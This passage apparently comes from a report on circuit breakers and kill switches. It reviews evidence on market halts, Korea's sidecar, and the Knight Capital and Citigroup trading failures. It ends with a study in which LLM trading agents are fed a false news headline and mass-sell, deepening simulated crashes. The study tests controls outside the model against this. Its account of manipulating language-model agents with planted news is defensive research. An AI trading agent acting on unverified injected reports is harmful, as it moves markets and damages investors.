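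The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, studied the same halts in *Circuit breakers and market quality* (2022), comparing trading before and after them in stocks near the cutoff for S&P 500 membership. On average, returns stabilized, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Accounts of the effect on trading costs conflict. The federation wrote in its abstract that they fell, but Investment Executive reported that the study found wider bid-ask spreads (the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest a seller will accept).

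The federation's choice of stocks helps test whether index membership matters. Stocks just inside the index behaved much like stocks just outside it, which suggests that membership made little difference. But both groups stopped trading, so the comparison can't show what happens without a halt.

A third study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, uses a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that a policy affects. In the example above, it would subtract one fall of 2.8 from another and correctly arrive at zero. The study found that the halts raised volatility and spreads immediately after reopening and also increased trading volume, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen hardest. It concludes that halts help stabilize the market despite making conditions worse at first.

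This design accounts for the ordinary fading of turbulence only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the halt. That is a strong assumption for a market-wide halt, because no US stock trades during it to serve as a comparison. The result is still a useful check on the before-and-after studies. The extra buying also fits the original purpose of a time-out better than lower volatility does, because it suggests that some investors used the 15 minutes to decide that prices had fallen too far.

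Moise found that after the single-stock pauses of early 2020, prices reversed in 76% of cases for large stocks and 79% for smaller ones. Moise interprets these cases as gaps in liquidity, meaning that too few people were willing to trade at that moment, and the rest as real news. If that is right, most pauses happened when the price was temporarily wrong. This doesn't show that the pauses corrected the price, since a gap in liquidity can also close while trading continues.

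Moise then compared securities that paused with others that had reached or come near their limits without pausing. Spreads were wider after pauses in both size groups, and prices became less efficient in smaller stocks. The comparison controls for volatility and volume, but a stock that stays at its limit for 15 seconds is probably in more trouble than one that recovers in five. That trouble, rather than the pause, may explain some of the wider spreads and lost efficiency.

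#### The sell-offs of 2025 and 2026

The market-wide rule halts trading so rarely that even violent markets may add nothing to the evidence. During the tariff sell-off of April 2025, the S&P 500 fell as much as 3.6% in early trading on 3 April, about half the drop needed to trigger the first halt (The Express Tribune, *Trump tariffs rattle markets, S&P 500 eyes 7% circuit breaker threshold*, 2025). Four days later, Japan's circuit breaker briefly suspended trading in stock-index futures (Free Malaysia Today, *Trading halts in focus as tariff tensions spark market swings*, 2025). South Korea has had far more halts, with repeated 20-minute stops in 2026, including one on 29 July (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026).

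Slow declines can avoid the US rule altogether. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling' as the AI selloff drags the S&P 500 into a correction* that a sell-off in AI shares had taken the S&P 500 more than 10% below its record by 20 November 2026. The rule measures each day's fall from the previous close, so ten daily falls of 1% would never trigger it.

### Halts in Europe

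European exchanges halt single stocks far more often than the US halts its whole market, which gives researchers much larger samples. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a study for the EU's securities regulator ESMA, followed 10,000 financial instruments from April to December 2016 and found 8,896 halts on 3,360 of them. More than 1,000 of the halts came on one day, after the UK voted to leave the EU.

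The study compared the ten minutes before each halt with the ten minutes after. After the halt, volatility was lower on most days and spreads were wider. To get clean readings, the study had to exclude about half the halts, including those near the start and end of the day and those within ten minutes of another halt. It acknowledges that halts in quick succession are the clearest cases of market stress. The main result therefore describes halts in calmer conditions, when they matter least.

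The study has no comparison group, and the ten minutes before each halt include the price jump that triggered it, so volatility would almost certainly have fallen afterwards even without a halt. The wider spreads are harder to explain this way, because spreads normally narrow as volatility falls. The increase suggests either that the halts made dealers cautious or that dealers were reacting to the news behind the price jump.

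Brugler and colleagues, writing for the Bank of England, avoided the bias in near-halts by measuring all the other stocks instead of the halted one. Their data cover 615 stocks in London in July and August 2011 and include 169 halts and 135 near-halts, in which a stock came within one percentage point of its limit but did not cross it in the next 15 minutes. They matched each halt with the five near-halts closest to it in date and time of day, then compared how the rest of the market traded over the following 15 minutes.

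Matching by time matters because halts tended to come earlier in the day, when all stocks are more volatile. Before the events, the rest of the market had about the same volatility and spreads in both groups, which makes the comparison more believable. The main remaining doubt is that a stock that crosses its limit may be reacting to different news from one that turns back, and this news may also affect other stocks.

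After a halt, volatility in the other stocks, measured by squared returns, was about 7% lower than after a near-halt. Measured by the more familiar standard deviation, it was about 3.5% lower. Spreads were about 1% narrower, which saves a buyer roughly 60 pence on a £10,000 purchase at the average spread. Brugler and colleagues describe the fall in volatility as half a standard deviation, but they divide a change in logarithms by the standard deviation of the unlogged figures. Using logarithms for both gives about one-seventh of a standard deviation. The result is also only just statistically significant by the usual standard.

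*Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers (Brugler and Linton, 2014), similarly concluded that a halt may not improve trading in the stock it stops but can keep trouble from spreading when markets fall. Brugler and colleagues cite a conflicting study by Cui and Gozluklu of 54 US halts, in which large price movements and heavy trading spread to other stocks. Brugler and colleagues suggest that differences between UK and US rules may explain the conflict, and warn that the two months they studied did not include the most severe kind of market-wide stress.

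### What halts cost

The most obvious drawback of halts is lost trading. The four halts of March 2020 closed the US stock market for an hour in total, and some stocks took up to 15 minutes more to reopen. Exchanges also cancelled about 5,000 options trades that reached the reporting system after the halts had begun. For most investors the wait is a nuisance, but some need to sell at once to raise cash, and the rule applies equally to them and to people who are panicking. Guillaumie and colleagues describe a theoretical model by Draus and Van Achter in which a halt does the most good when few traders have such urgent needs.

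Halting trading on one exchange can also reduce it on others. Many European stocks trade on several venues, and Guillaumie and colleagues found that when the main one halted a stock, trading in it largely stopped on the rest, even though they remained open. Investors were waiting for the main exchange to set a price.

Wider spreads raise costs for everyone who trades after the halt. A buyer pays roughly half the spread, so if it widens from 0.1% to 0.2%, buying $10,000 of shares costs about $5 more. That amount is trivial for one person but adds up over a day's trading in a large stock.

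The last drawback of halts is that they delay justified price changes. When a company's prospects have worsened, a halt keeps the price too high for longer, which misinforms anyone who relies on it. In Moise's sample, between a fifth and a quarter of pauses were followed by a further move in the same direction. Kodres reports that in most theoretical models, halts are harmful compared with unimpeded trading because of this delay. Halts fare better in models where some traders know more than others.

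Kodres also gives a reason for halts that applies even if they don't calm markets. A pause gives the clearing house, which guarantees payment on futures trades, time to check its members' finances and collect money from those with losses. It also lets overloaded systems catch up. Studies of volatility and spreads would miss this benefit almost entirely, even if a halt prevented a default.

These gaps make it hard to put market halts into the break-even formula. The studies do not convert falls in volatility into money saved. They give some idea of *C*, the cost of a false stop, but very little idea of *B*.

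### Stopping a market and stopping an algorithm

Market halts are weaker evidence for stop conditions on individual algorithms than their long record might suggest. They stop everyone on a venue, and they are triggered by prices, which don't show whether any program is at fault. Knight Capital's faulty software never triggered the market-wide halt, though a limit on the firm's own losses could have caught the fault early.

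When a firm stops one faulty program, spreads should widen and prices should be delayed much less than when an exchange halts the whole market, because other traders can usually take the program's place. During a market-wide halt, nobody can step in to buy.

Algorithms can keep submitting orders during a market halt, because exchanges stop matching orders but generally keep accepting them. Connault found that traders added orders throughout the halt of 9 March 2020. Just before one large fund reopened, the highest bid in its order book was $205 and the lowest offer was $187, so normal trading would have matched those orders at once. Connault notes that computers don't need 15 minutes to run an auction, and that long halts are meant to help people.

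The restart rule is also much cruder than one a firm would want for its own software. The hotel cooling controller could return to service only once its predicted rate of violations was low. When a 7% fall halts trading, US exchanges start reopening after 15 minutes whether or not anyone has found a fault, so a broken program can resume trading too.

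## Can a halt rule wear out, or bring on the fall it guards against?

A halt rule can wear out. South Korea suspends program trading (computer-run orders for whole baskets of shares) when stock-index futures move 5%, and in 2026 it did so more often than in the previous 24 years combined. It is harder to show that a halt rule has brought on a fall. There are good theoretical reasons to expect a magnet effect, in which prices move faster toward a halt level because traders expect the halt. The evidence from real markets is mixed, and the effect probably depends on how much traders lose if a halt stops them from trading.

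### How an expected halt moves prices

Suppose a market must close for the day if it falls 5%, and it is now down 4.5%. An investor who needs cash by evening has a reason to sell immediately, even at a poor price. If enough investors do this, their selling causes the halt. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam made a similar argument in 1994.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) reach a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* without assuming that anyone urgently needs cash. An earlier draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) explains the mechanism in a market with no hidden information and no shortage of traders. Two groups of investors trade one stock and lend to each other. They disagree only about how fast the stock's value will grow, and neither group will accept any risk of losing everything. If the price falls 5%, the market closes for the rest of the day.

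While the market is open, the price is a weighted average of what the two groups think the stock is worth:

price = 1 / (*w* / *V*₁ + (1 − *w*) / *V*₂)

Here *w* is the optimists' share of all wealth, *V*₁ is the price if everybody were an optimist, and *V*₂ is the price if everybody were a pessimist. If the optimists own 90% of the wealth and value the stock at $100, while the pessimists value it at $98, the price is $99.80.

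The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more stock. In the draft's main example, they hold about three times their own wealth in shares. An investor who buys shares with $100 of savings and $200 of loans loses everything if the shares fall by a third. The investor can sell as the price falls while the market is open, but not after it closes. So nobody is willing to hold shares with borrowed money when the market closes.

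With no borrowers left, the pessimists have nobody to lend to and must put all their own wealth into the stock, which they will do only at $98. The closing price is therefore $98, however few pessimists there are. As a result, a halt does more damage when pessimists are rare. If the two groups were equally rich, the open-market price would be $98.99, and the drop to $98 would be about 1%. When the pessimists own only a tenth of the wealth, the drop is 1.8%.

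The optimists know this in advance, so they start selling before the price reaches the threshold. Bad news then lowers the price both because the stock is worth less and because the halt is closer, so volatility rises near the threshold. In the draft's example, volatility without a halt rule is a little over 3% a day. With the rule, it reaches 6% if the price hits the threshold a quarter of the way through the day, but only 4.5% if that happens three-quarters of the way through, because a closure would trap investors for less time.

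Higher volatility makes a halt more likely. If a price is 1% above the threshold half an hour before the end of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, and moves at random with a volatility of 3% a day, it has about a 23% chance of hitting the threshold before the close. At 6%, the chance is about 55%. The effect is negligible when the price is far from the threshold. It also fades just before a halt, when the price would almost certainly reach the threshold anyway.

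The draft therefore warns that a regulator who studies past prices to see how often a 5% fall occurs will underestimate how often a 5% halt would occur, because nobody was expecting a halt when those prices were recorded. The regulator may then set the threshold too tight.

In the model, a halt makes very large daily price ranges rarer, almost by definition, since trading stops. But it also makes medium-sized ranges more common and raises volatility during the day. A regulator who looked only at the worst days would miss these effects and conclude that the rule was working.

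#### Who gains and who loses

The 2017 draft concluded that halts make investors worse off, because they prevent people from sharing risk. An investor who holds too much stock wants to sell some to a person better able to bear a loss, and a halt blocks that trade.

The published version is less negative. Some people trade on mistaken beliefs and lose money on average, so closing the market protects them from their own bets. Chen and colleagues conclude that a halt can raise or lower overall welfare, depending on whether risk sharing or irrational speculation is the more important reason for trading. Nobody can tell directly from market data which reason matters more, because a sale made from panic looks the same on the exchange as one made to reduce risk.

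### China in January 2016

After violent price swings in 2015, China's securities regulator introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both levels on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, and again on 7 January. That same day, the regulator announced that it would suspend the rule from 8 January.

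The table compares those two days with the US halts of 1997 and 2020.

| Date | First halt | Second level | What happened at the second level |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 4.5%, 30 minutes | About 7.1%, market closes for the day | Reached 24 minutes after reopening |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5%, 15 minutes | 7%, market closes for the day | Reached 7 minutes after reopening |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5%, 15 minutes | 7%, market closes for the day | Reached; market closed 30 minutes after it first opened |
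| US, four days in March 2020 | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, another 15 minutes | Never reached |

Chance explains part of the apparent magnet effect in the Chinese case, because the two halt levels were only two percentage points apart. If prices move at random with a volatility of 3% a day, an index that has just fallen 5% with half the trading day left has about a one in three chance of reaching 7%. A second halt soon after the first would therefore have been fairly common even if no trader had known about the rule.

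The speed is much harder to explain. Under the same assumptions, the chance of a 5% loss growing to 7% within seven minutes is well below one in 10,000. Even if volatility doubled, as it does in the model, the chance would be only about 4%. Something else was pushing prices down. Traders may have been rushing to sell before the market closed, which would be a magnet effect. Sell orders may have piled up during the 15-minute halt, or the news may have been getting worse. The price record fits all three explanations.

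Research on the US halts of March 2020 found that traders held back as the index approached the threshold instead of rushing to sell. This evidence is limited, because most of those halts came too soon after the opening for anyone to anticipate them. The 13% threshold provides a better test. On 16 March the index fell to within a percentage point of it and closed almost as low, without reaching it. If nearing a threshold strongly encouraged selling, the index should have fallen the rest of the way. However, Chen and colleagues report that their own empirical analysis supports the model, which predicts heavier trading and a greater risk of sharp drops near a threshold.

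These findings may conflict less than they seem to. In the model, people sell early because a closure would trap them until the next day. China's second level closed the market for the rest of the day, as did the US level in 1997. In March 2020, a 13% fall would have halted US trading for about 15 minutes, and closing the market for the day would have taken a much larger fall, of 20%. If this explanation is right, the most dangerous design is a long closure set just beyond a short halt. Seven halt days are too few to be confident of this, and traders in 2020 had years to get used to their rule, while the Chinese rule was new.

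### Korea's sidecar

Korea's rule against program trading is called a sidecar. It is closer to a stop condition on algorithms than a market-wide halt is, because other traders can carry on. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, dates its introduction to 1996. The current version, according to Im (2026) in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, dates from 2001. On the KOSPI, the main share market, it works as follows:

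1. The exchange compares the price of futures on the KOSPI 200 index with the previous day's close.
2. If futures are up or down by at least 5% for one minute, the exchange suspends program orders in that direction for five minutes. After a fall it suspends program selling, and after a rise, program buying.
3. Ordinary share orders and all futures trading continue.

When futures fall faster than shares, a program can profit by buying the cheap futures and selling the shares, which pushes share prices down too. The sidecar is meant to keep the fall from spreading this way by interrupting the share sales. But the same programs normally keep futures and shares in line, so the gap between them can widen during the suspension.

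The KOSPI had three sidecars in 2025, Park reported in *"68 Times This Year Alone"* (2026, in Korean). In 2026 it had 49 by 23 September, compared with 26 in 2008, during the global financial crisis. NewsTomato's *KOSPI Falls More Than 4%* (2026, in Korean) reported that they resumed on 13 October after a lull of nearly two months. The count reached 62 by 25 November, and Edaily's *KOSPI Slides to the 4,700s in a Day* (2026, in Korean) puts the total for the previous 24 years at 60. Edaily reported that the exchange imposed another on 4 December.

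The exchange activated a sidecar on four trading days in a row, from 20 to 25 November. The first two stopped program selling, the third stopped program buying, and the fourth stopped selling again. The exchange had not changed the trigger. On 24 November, The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026) still gave it as a 5% move lasting one minute.

Korea's full circuit breaker, which stops all share trading for 20 minutes after an 8% fall, has also been triggered often. The halt on 6 November was the exchange's tenth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). It began three minutes after the market opened. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that the sidecar, a milder measure with a lower threshold, followed at 9:34 a.m., shortly after trading resumed.

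#### Critics and defenders

Critics told Lee that orders build up during the five-minute halt and flood in afterward, and that so short a pause is unlikely to change anyone's mind about the market. They also suspect a magnet effect, in which traders rush to place orders as futures near the 5% threshold. The one-minute condition may make this worse because it gives program traders up to 60 seconds' notice, though it also filters out brief spikes, as Meta's count of bad readings does.

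Any magnet effect should be much weaker than China's, however, because a sidecar is brief and investors can still place ordinary sell orders or sell futures while it lasts. The counts do not suggest a strong effect either. In the model of Chen and colleagues, a limit on falls attracts prices while a limit on rises has the opposite effect. Edaily's *A Stock Market Where Sidecars Are Routine* (2026, in Korean) reports that 24 of the first 49 sidecars in 2026 followed rises and 25 followed falls. This is only a rough test, since a sidecar is far milder than the closure in the model and the market had also risen steeply.

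On 28 and 29 July, a sidecar failed to prevent a full halt later in the day, which critics count against the rule. Those were among the worst days of the year, when any mild measure would have struggled. There were only ten full halts by 6 November, so at least 15 of the 25 sidecars triggered by falls must have passed without one. That doesn't show the sidecars helped, since most large falls end before they reach 8% anyway.

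Im reports a more basic criticism, that the sidecar responds the same way to a 5% move in futures whatever the cause. Such a move could mean that the market is breaking down, that futures and share prices have briefly diverged, or that somebody has placed one very large program trade. A stop might prevent harm in the first case, but in the second it holds back the trades that would close the gap.

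Seo, a business professor at Sangmyung University, argues in *Time to Restore Trust in the "Emergency Bell"* (2026, in Korean) that an alarm sounding every other day becomes everyday noise. Park goes further in *Time to Discuss Abolishing the Sidecar* (2026, in Korean), pointing out that other advanced markets have already dropped the measure.

The exchange told Park that the sidecar is a safety valve that keeps shocks in futures from spreading to shares, and that it would improve the rule if necessary. Shin Se-don, an economist at Sookmyung Women's University, told Lee that a correction was inevitable after the market had overheated, and that nobody had complained while prices were rising abnormally. The sidecar was never designed to stop the fall, so this is a fair defense against the charge that it failed to do so, but it doesn't answer Seo's point.

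The US introduced its own sidecar in 1988 and dropped it in 1999. Lee reports that it did so after the SEC found that halts can interfere with price discovery, the process by which trading reveals what shares are worth. That objection applies to every kind of halt, yet the US kept its market-wide circuit breaker and later added price bands for single stocks. The decision therefore suggests that the sidecar's benefits were too small to outweigh its harm, not that halts in general do more harm than good.

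### Why fixed thresholds age

The simplest explanation for Korea's record is that the market became more volatile while the threshold stayed at 5%. A modest rise in volatility can cause a very large rise in halts. The table assumes random price moves, 250 trading days a year, and at most one halt a day, and it leaves out the one-minute condition.

| Daily volatility | Days per year with a 5% move | Threshold that would give about six halts per year |
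|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.4 | 3.75% |
| 2% | 6 | 5% |
| 3% | 48 | 7.5% |
| 4% | 106 | 10% |

In this simple model, doubling volatility from 1.5% to 3% makes halts more than 100 times as frequent. Real markets have more extreme days than the model predicts, so it underestimates how often halts occur in calm years, but the pattern is similar to Korea's jump from three sidecars to more than 60.

The old US thresholds were set in points of the Dow, so they became outdated as share prices rose. Switching to percentages solved that problem but did not account for changes in volatility, so Korea's percentage threshold could become outdated too.

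One proposal is to tie halts to volatility instead of price alone. An exchange could stop trading when measured volatility passes a set level. Or it could keep a price threshold and rescale it regularly, for example to two and a half times recent daily volatility, as in the last column of the table. Halts would then stay rare in turbulent years and still be possible in calm ones.

A serious weakness of rescaling is that the threshold loosens as a market gradually becomes more dangerous. A 10% fall that would ruin an investor in a calm year would also ruin them in a volatile one. Rescaling therefore suits a rule meant to detect unusual behavior much better than one meant to limit losses.

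Triggering halts on volatility might reduce the magnet effect, because traders can see exactly how far a price is from the 5% threshold but would have to estimate how close the market was to a volatility limit. It could also backfire if traders who expect a halt make prices more volatile, as in the model, because their selling would push volatility directly toward the limit.

Hong Kong avoids some of these problems by changing both what triggers the rule and what the rule does. Lee explains that the rule compares a major stock's likely next price with its price five minutes earlier. If the difference is too large, trading continues for five minutes within a fixed price band. Investors can still sell, so they have less reason to rush. The reference price is never more than a few minutes old, but somebody still has to choose the percentage limit, which can become outdated like Korea's.

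### What carries over to other algorithms

A threshold based on normal behavior becomes outdated if that behavior changes and the threshold doesn't. Suppose a platform pauses a recommender when users file 10,000 complaints in a day. If the number of users doubles, complaints will double at the same complaint rate, and the platform may have to pause a recommender that is no worse than before. A limit on complaints per million views would be more reliable as the platform grows. Airbnb's rule for ending trials already has this advantage because it uses a percentage fall in a metric. Physical limits shouldn't be rescaled, because a pipe that bursts at a certain pressure will do so however much the average pressure has risen.

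Seo's worry about noise applies only where a stop works partly by influencing people. A sidecar holds back program orders as effectively the sixtieth time as the first, but its warning to investors fades. A rule that depends on people pausing to think, such as a soft block or a screen-time reminder, can therefore lose most of its value through overuse. An interlock that closes a valve works even if people ignore it, unless the operators become annoyed enough to bypass it.

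People can act ahead of a halt only if they know the threshold and can see the signal approaching it, and they have reason to do so only if they would lose by being caught in the halt. All three conditions hold for a market-wide halt. They are less likely to hold for a firm's limit on its own trading program, since outsiders usually know neither the limit nor the firm's losses. A firm can also keep its threshold secret, which an exchange can't easily do. But the firm's own traders may know the limit and change their positions to stay just inside it.

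A simple program doesn't anticipate a halt. Blue Fire's program kept sending oversized orders until the rejections shut it down, because its behavior didn't depend on how close it was to the limit. The warning about past data doesn't apply to an algorithm like this, so an engineer can run old logs through a proposed stop condition and reasonably estimate how often it would act if conditions stay similar. An exchange planning a new market halt can't do this with the same confidence.

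A learned controller falls somewhere in between. If its training never included the stop condition, it is no more likely to react to the threshold than Blue Fire's program was. If its training included stops or penalties, it may learn to keep well away from the limit, which is usually what the designer wants. But a cooling controller rewarded for saving energy may also learn to choose the warmest setting allowed, because that uses the least energy. It would then run close to the limit much of the time, and a small disturbance, such as a warm afternoon, could cause a stop.

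## Should every trading bot carry its own kill switch?

Every program that sends orders without a person approving each one should be subject to an automatic stop. But the stop should be outside the program, at the last point before orders reach the exchange, where a fault in the program can't disable it. The failures at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 show the need for this, because both firms kept trading despite having limits, alerts and people watching screens.

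### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US shares. Its routing program, SMARS, split customers' orders ("parent" orders) into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong.

The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had a simple stop condition. It counted the shares traded for each parent order and sent no more child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code without retesting Power Peg.

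In late July 2012 Knight installed new software to replace Power Peg on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg, so on the eighth server a new type of customer order would start Power Peg.

On 1 August, events ran as follows:

1. From 8:01 a.m. until the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
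2. At 9:30 a.m. the market opened. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders for parents that were already complete.
3. Senior staff noticed a large position growing in an account for unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but their monitoring tool could not block orders, sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limit.
4. Technicians tried to fix the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those too.
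5. After about 45 minutes, Knight stopped the orders.

The router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost over $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight made over half the trades. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the US market access rule, according to the SEC (2013).

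If the unwanted position grew steadily, it grew by about $2.5 million per second, so an automatic version of the $2 million limit would have acted within about a second.

Knight had automatic loss limits on some strategies in one trading group. Such limits could not have caught this fault because it was in the router, which handled orders after other systems had created them. A kill switch inside each trading strategy would have missed it for the same reason.

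### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

At Citigroup's London desk, a trader gave the selling algorithm the wrong instruction, and the algorithm worked as designed. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The timeline comes from separate *Final Notices* (2024) by two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises market conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of large financial firms.

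| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:54 a.m. | The trader types 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. This creates a $444 billion basket of 349 orders. |
| 8:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings. The trader overrides all those that allow it. Hard blocks remove $248 billion of orders, and the trader confirms the other $196 billion. |
| 8:56:40 | The algorithm starts selling. Within six seconds, 284 alerts about large orders reach a monitoring desk. |
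| About 9:01 | An index of European shares outside the UK is just over 4% below its previous close. |
| 9:07 | The trader checks a risk screen and finds a large, growing position that should not be there. |
| 9:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the basket. The algorithm has sold $1.4 billion of shares. |
| 9:31 | A second monitoring team emails the first desk about the alerts. It gets no reply and follows up four hours later. |

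The hard blocks rejected any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. No hard block covered the whole basket, though Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The other 646 warnings were soft blocks. The trader could see only 18 lines without scrolling and could override every soft block at once.

A failed data feed weakened two more checks. One soft block warned about baskets above $100 million, but without the feed it could not show this basket's value. The trader's screen also used a default price of −1 for the index, multiplied it by 58 million units and showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended trade. A safer system would refuse an order whose value it cannot calculate.

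Once selling began, other automatic controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion, but another 42 worth $24.6 billion remained active. One control suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far, but it caught only eight orders. Citigroup staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% during the turbulence of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it for two years, so it stayed loose after markets calmed down. Korea's sidecar threshold, by contrast, became too tight when its market grew more volatile.

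The human monitors did no better. The staff who usually did the monitoring were on leave, and the desk covering for them did not report the alerts. Its staff called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. The second team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts.

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million. The PRA considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly criticized the firm's trading controls since 2018.

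Within two weeks, Citigroup added a $4 billion hard block on baskets, cut the limit on single orders to $250 million and returned the price control to 5%. The new basket limit would have stopped the $444 billion mistake. The other limits still matter because a mistaken $3 billion basket, more than twice what the algorithm sold that morning, would fall below the basket limit.

### Layers of control

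A trading firm needs several kinds of limits because each kind misses some faults. The table shows how four of them performed in the two cases.

| Control | What it does | Knight | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on each order | Rejects or flags an order with an unusual size or price | Had a price limit, which did not cover the 212 orders | Blocked $248 billion, but the limits were too loose |
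| Check on the total | Compares child orders with their parent, or all orders with the firm's capital | Counter disconnected; no automatic firm-wide limit | No hard block on the whole basket |
| Position or loss limit | Stops trading when holdings or losses pass a set level | $2 million limit that could not stop orders | Risk screen showed the position, but only to people who looked |
| Cancellation of open orders | Withdraws everything that has not yet traded | No procedure for when to disconnect the router | Trader cancelled by hand after 14 minutes of selling |

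Size limits on single orders would have done little at Knight, because its average trade was only about 100 shares and the fault was visible only in the total. A check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have caught the problem at once, and the SEC criticized Knight for not having one.

A loss limit works even for faults that nobody anticipated, but only after the firm has lost money. A kill switch can work at any stage, but a person or program has to trigger it. At Knight, the technicians kept looking for the cause while the router was still sending orders. A rule to disconnect the router before investigating would probably have prevented most of the loss.

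Soft blocks are a poor fit for bots because they depend on a person reading the warning before the order goes out. If a program sends orders by itself, the warning has to go to monitoring staff, who may not react in time.

### What the law requires

In the US, SEC Rule 15c3-5, also called the market access rule, covers brokers that can send orders directly to exchanges. The SEC explains that such a broker must:

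- block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole;
- block erroneous orders, meaning those with an unreasonable price or size and those that look like duplicates;
- review its controls regularly, with the chief executive certifying each year that they comply.

The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and judged them good enough. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

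The EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, RTS 6, requires a kill switch. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys says Article 12 of the UK's version requires an effective kill switch that can immediately withdraw unexecuted orders. This duty applies to the trading firm, so it doesn't require a separate switch inside each bot.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how regulators should judge compliance. The briefing is not binding. It draws on a review that followed the flash crash in Nordic shares in 2022, on the day of Citigroup's mistake. Several of its points would have applied directly to the two cases:

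- **Hard blocks** are mandatory. Traders must not be able to override them, or to get around them by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.
- **Soft blocks** are strongly recommended. Overriding one should take some effort, such as typing the order again.
- **Split orders** need limits on both parent and child orders, plus a running total so that a looping program can't trade more than the parent order allows.
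- **Thresholds** need regular review, based partly on how often each one has been triggered.
- **Monitoring** needs two sets of people, the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk team that doesn't answer to that trader.

The rule on overrides addresses a common weakness. A limit that traders can change whenever they like is a soft block, even if the firm calls it a hard one. The PRA found that traders on another Citigroup desk changed a size limit 985 times in about a year without the required approval.

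ESMA treats the kill switch as one of several responses to an alert. A firm might stop one algorithm in one stock, stop it everywhere, or withdraw from a market. A firm that rents its software must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

### Bots that use language models

Some newer trading bots use large language models to read news and decide what to buy or sell. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 published designs. None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model, and one design took over four minutes to make a decision. Seven of the designs have public code, none of which enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. These seven are research prototypes that can't send orders to a real market by themselves, so a firm that uses one could still add its own limits.

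Wang and Saxena then simulated what could happen without such limits. They first prompted three models to say how to trade a position of 300 shares, and collected 324 responses from each model. They varied the recent price move, whether the position was losing money, and whether the model received a false report of bad news about the company.

After the false report, the DeepSeek and Gemini models always sold, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. The models nearly always sold the whole position when they sold. When prices fell without news, Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought and sometimes sold.

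The simulated market had one stock, worth exactly $100 a share, and ran for an hour at a time. Up to 800 agents traded according to the models' measured answers. Each held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. Other traders bought when the price was below $100 and sold when it was above.

Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks hit the market:

- **A false headline**, which lowered the price by only 0.1% if no agents were present.
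- **An ordinary large sale** of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowered it by 2.6%.
- **An outside crash**, caused by a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes, which lowered it by 9.2%.

Wang and Saxena tested three controls that work outside the model. A freeze blocks all new orders from the agents for ten minutes if the price falls within one minute by more than three standard deviations, as measured in calm trading. Hard limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost more than 3%. A source check makes agents ignore a headline until a second source confirms it.

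The table shows the largest fall in each run, averaged over 50 runs with 400 agents that behave like DeepSeek. In the last row, a version of the US pause for single stocks replaces these controls.

| Setting | False headline | Ordinary sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
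| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three controls | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The 400 agents held 120,000 shares between them, the same number as in the ordinary sale. Their selling after the headline did nearly four times as much damage because it happened within about four minutes instead of ten. Each agent's order was worth only $30,000, so a size limit on single orders would probably not have blocked any of them.

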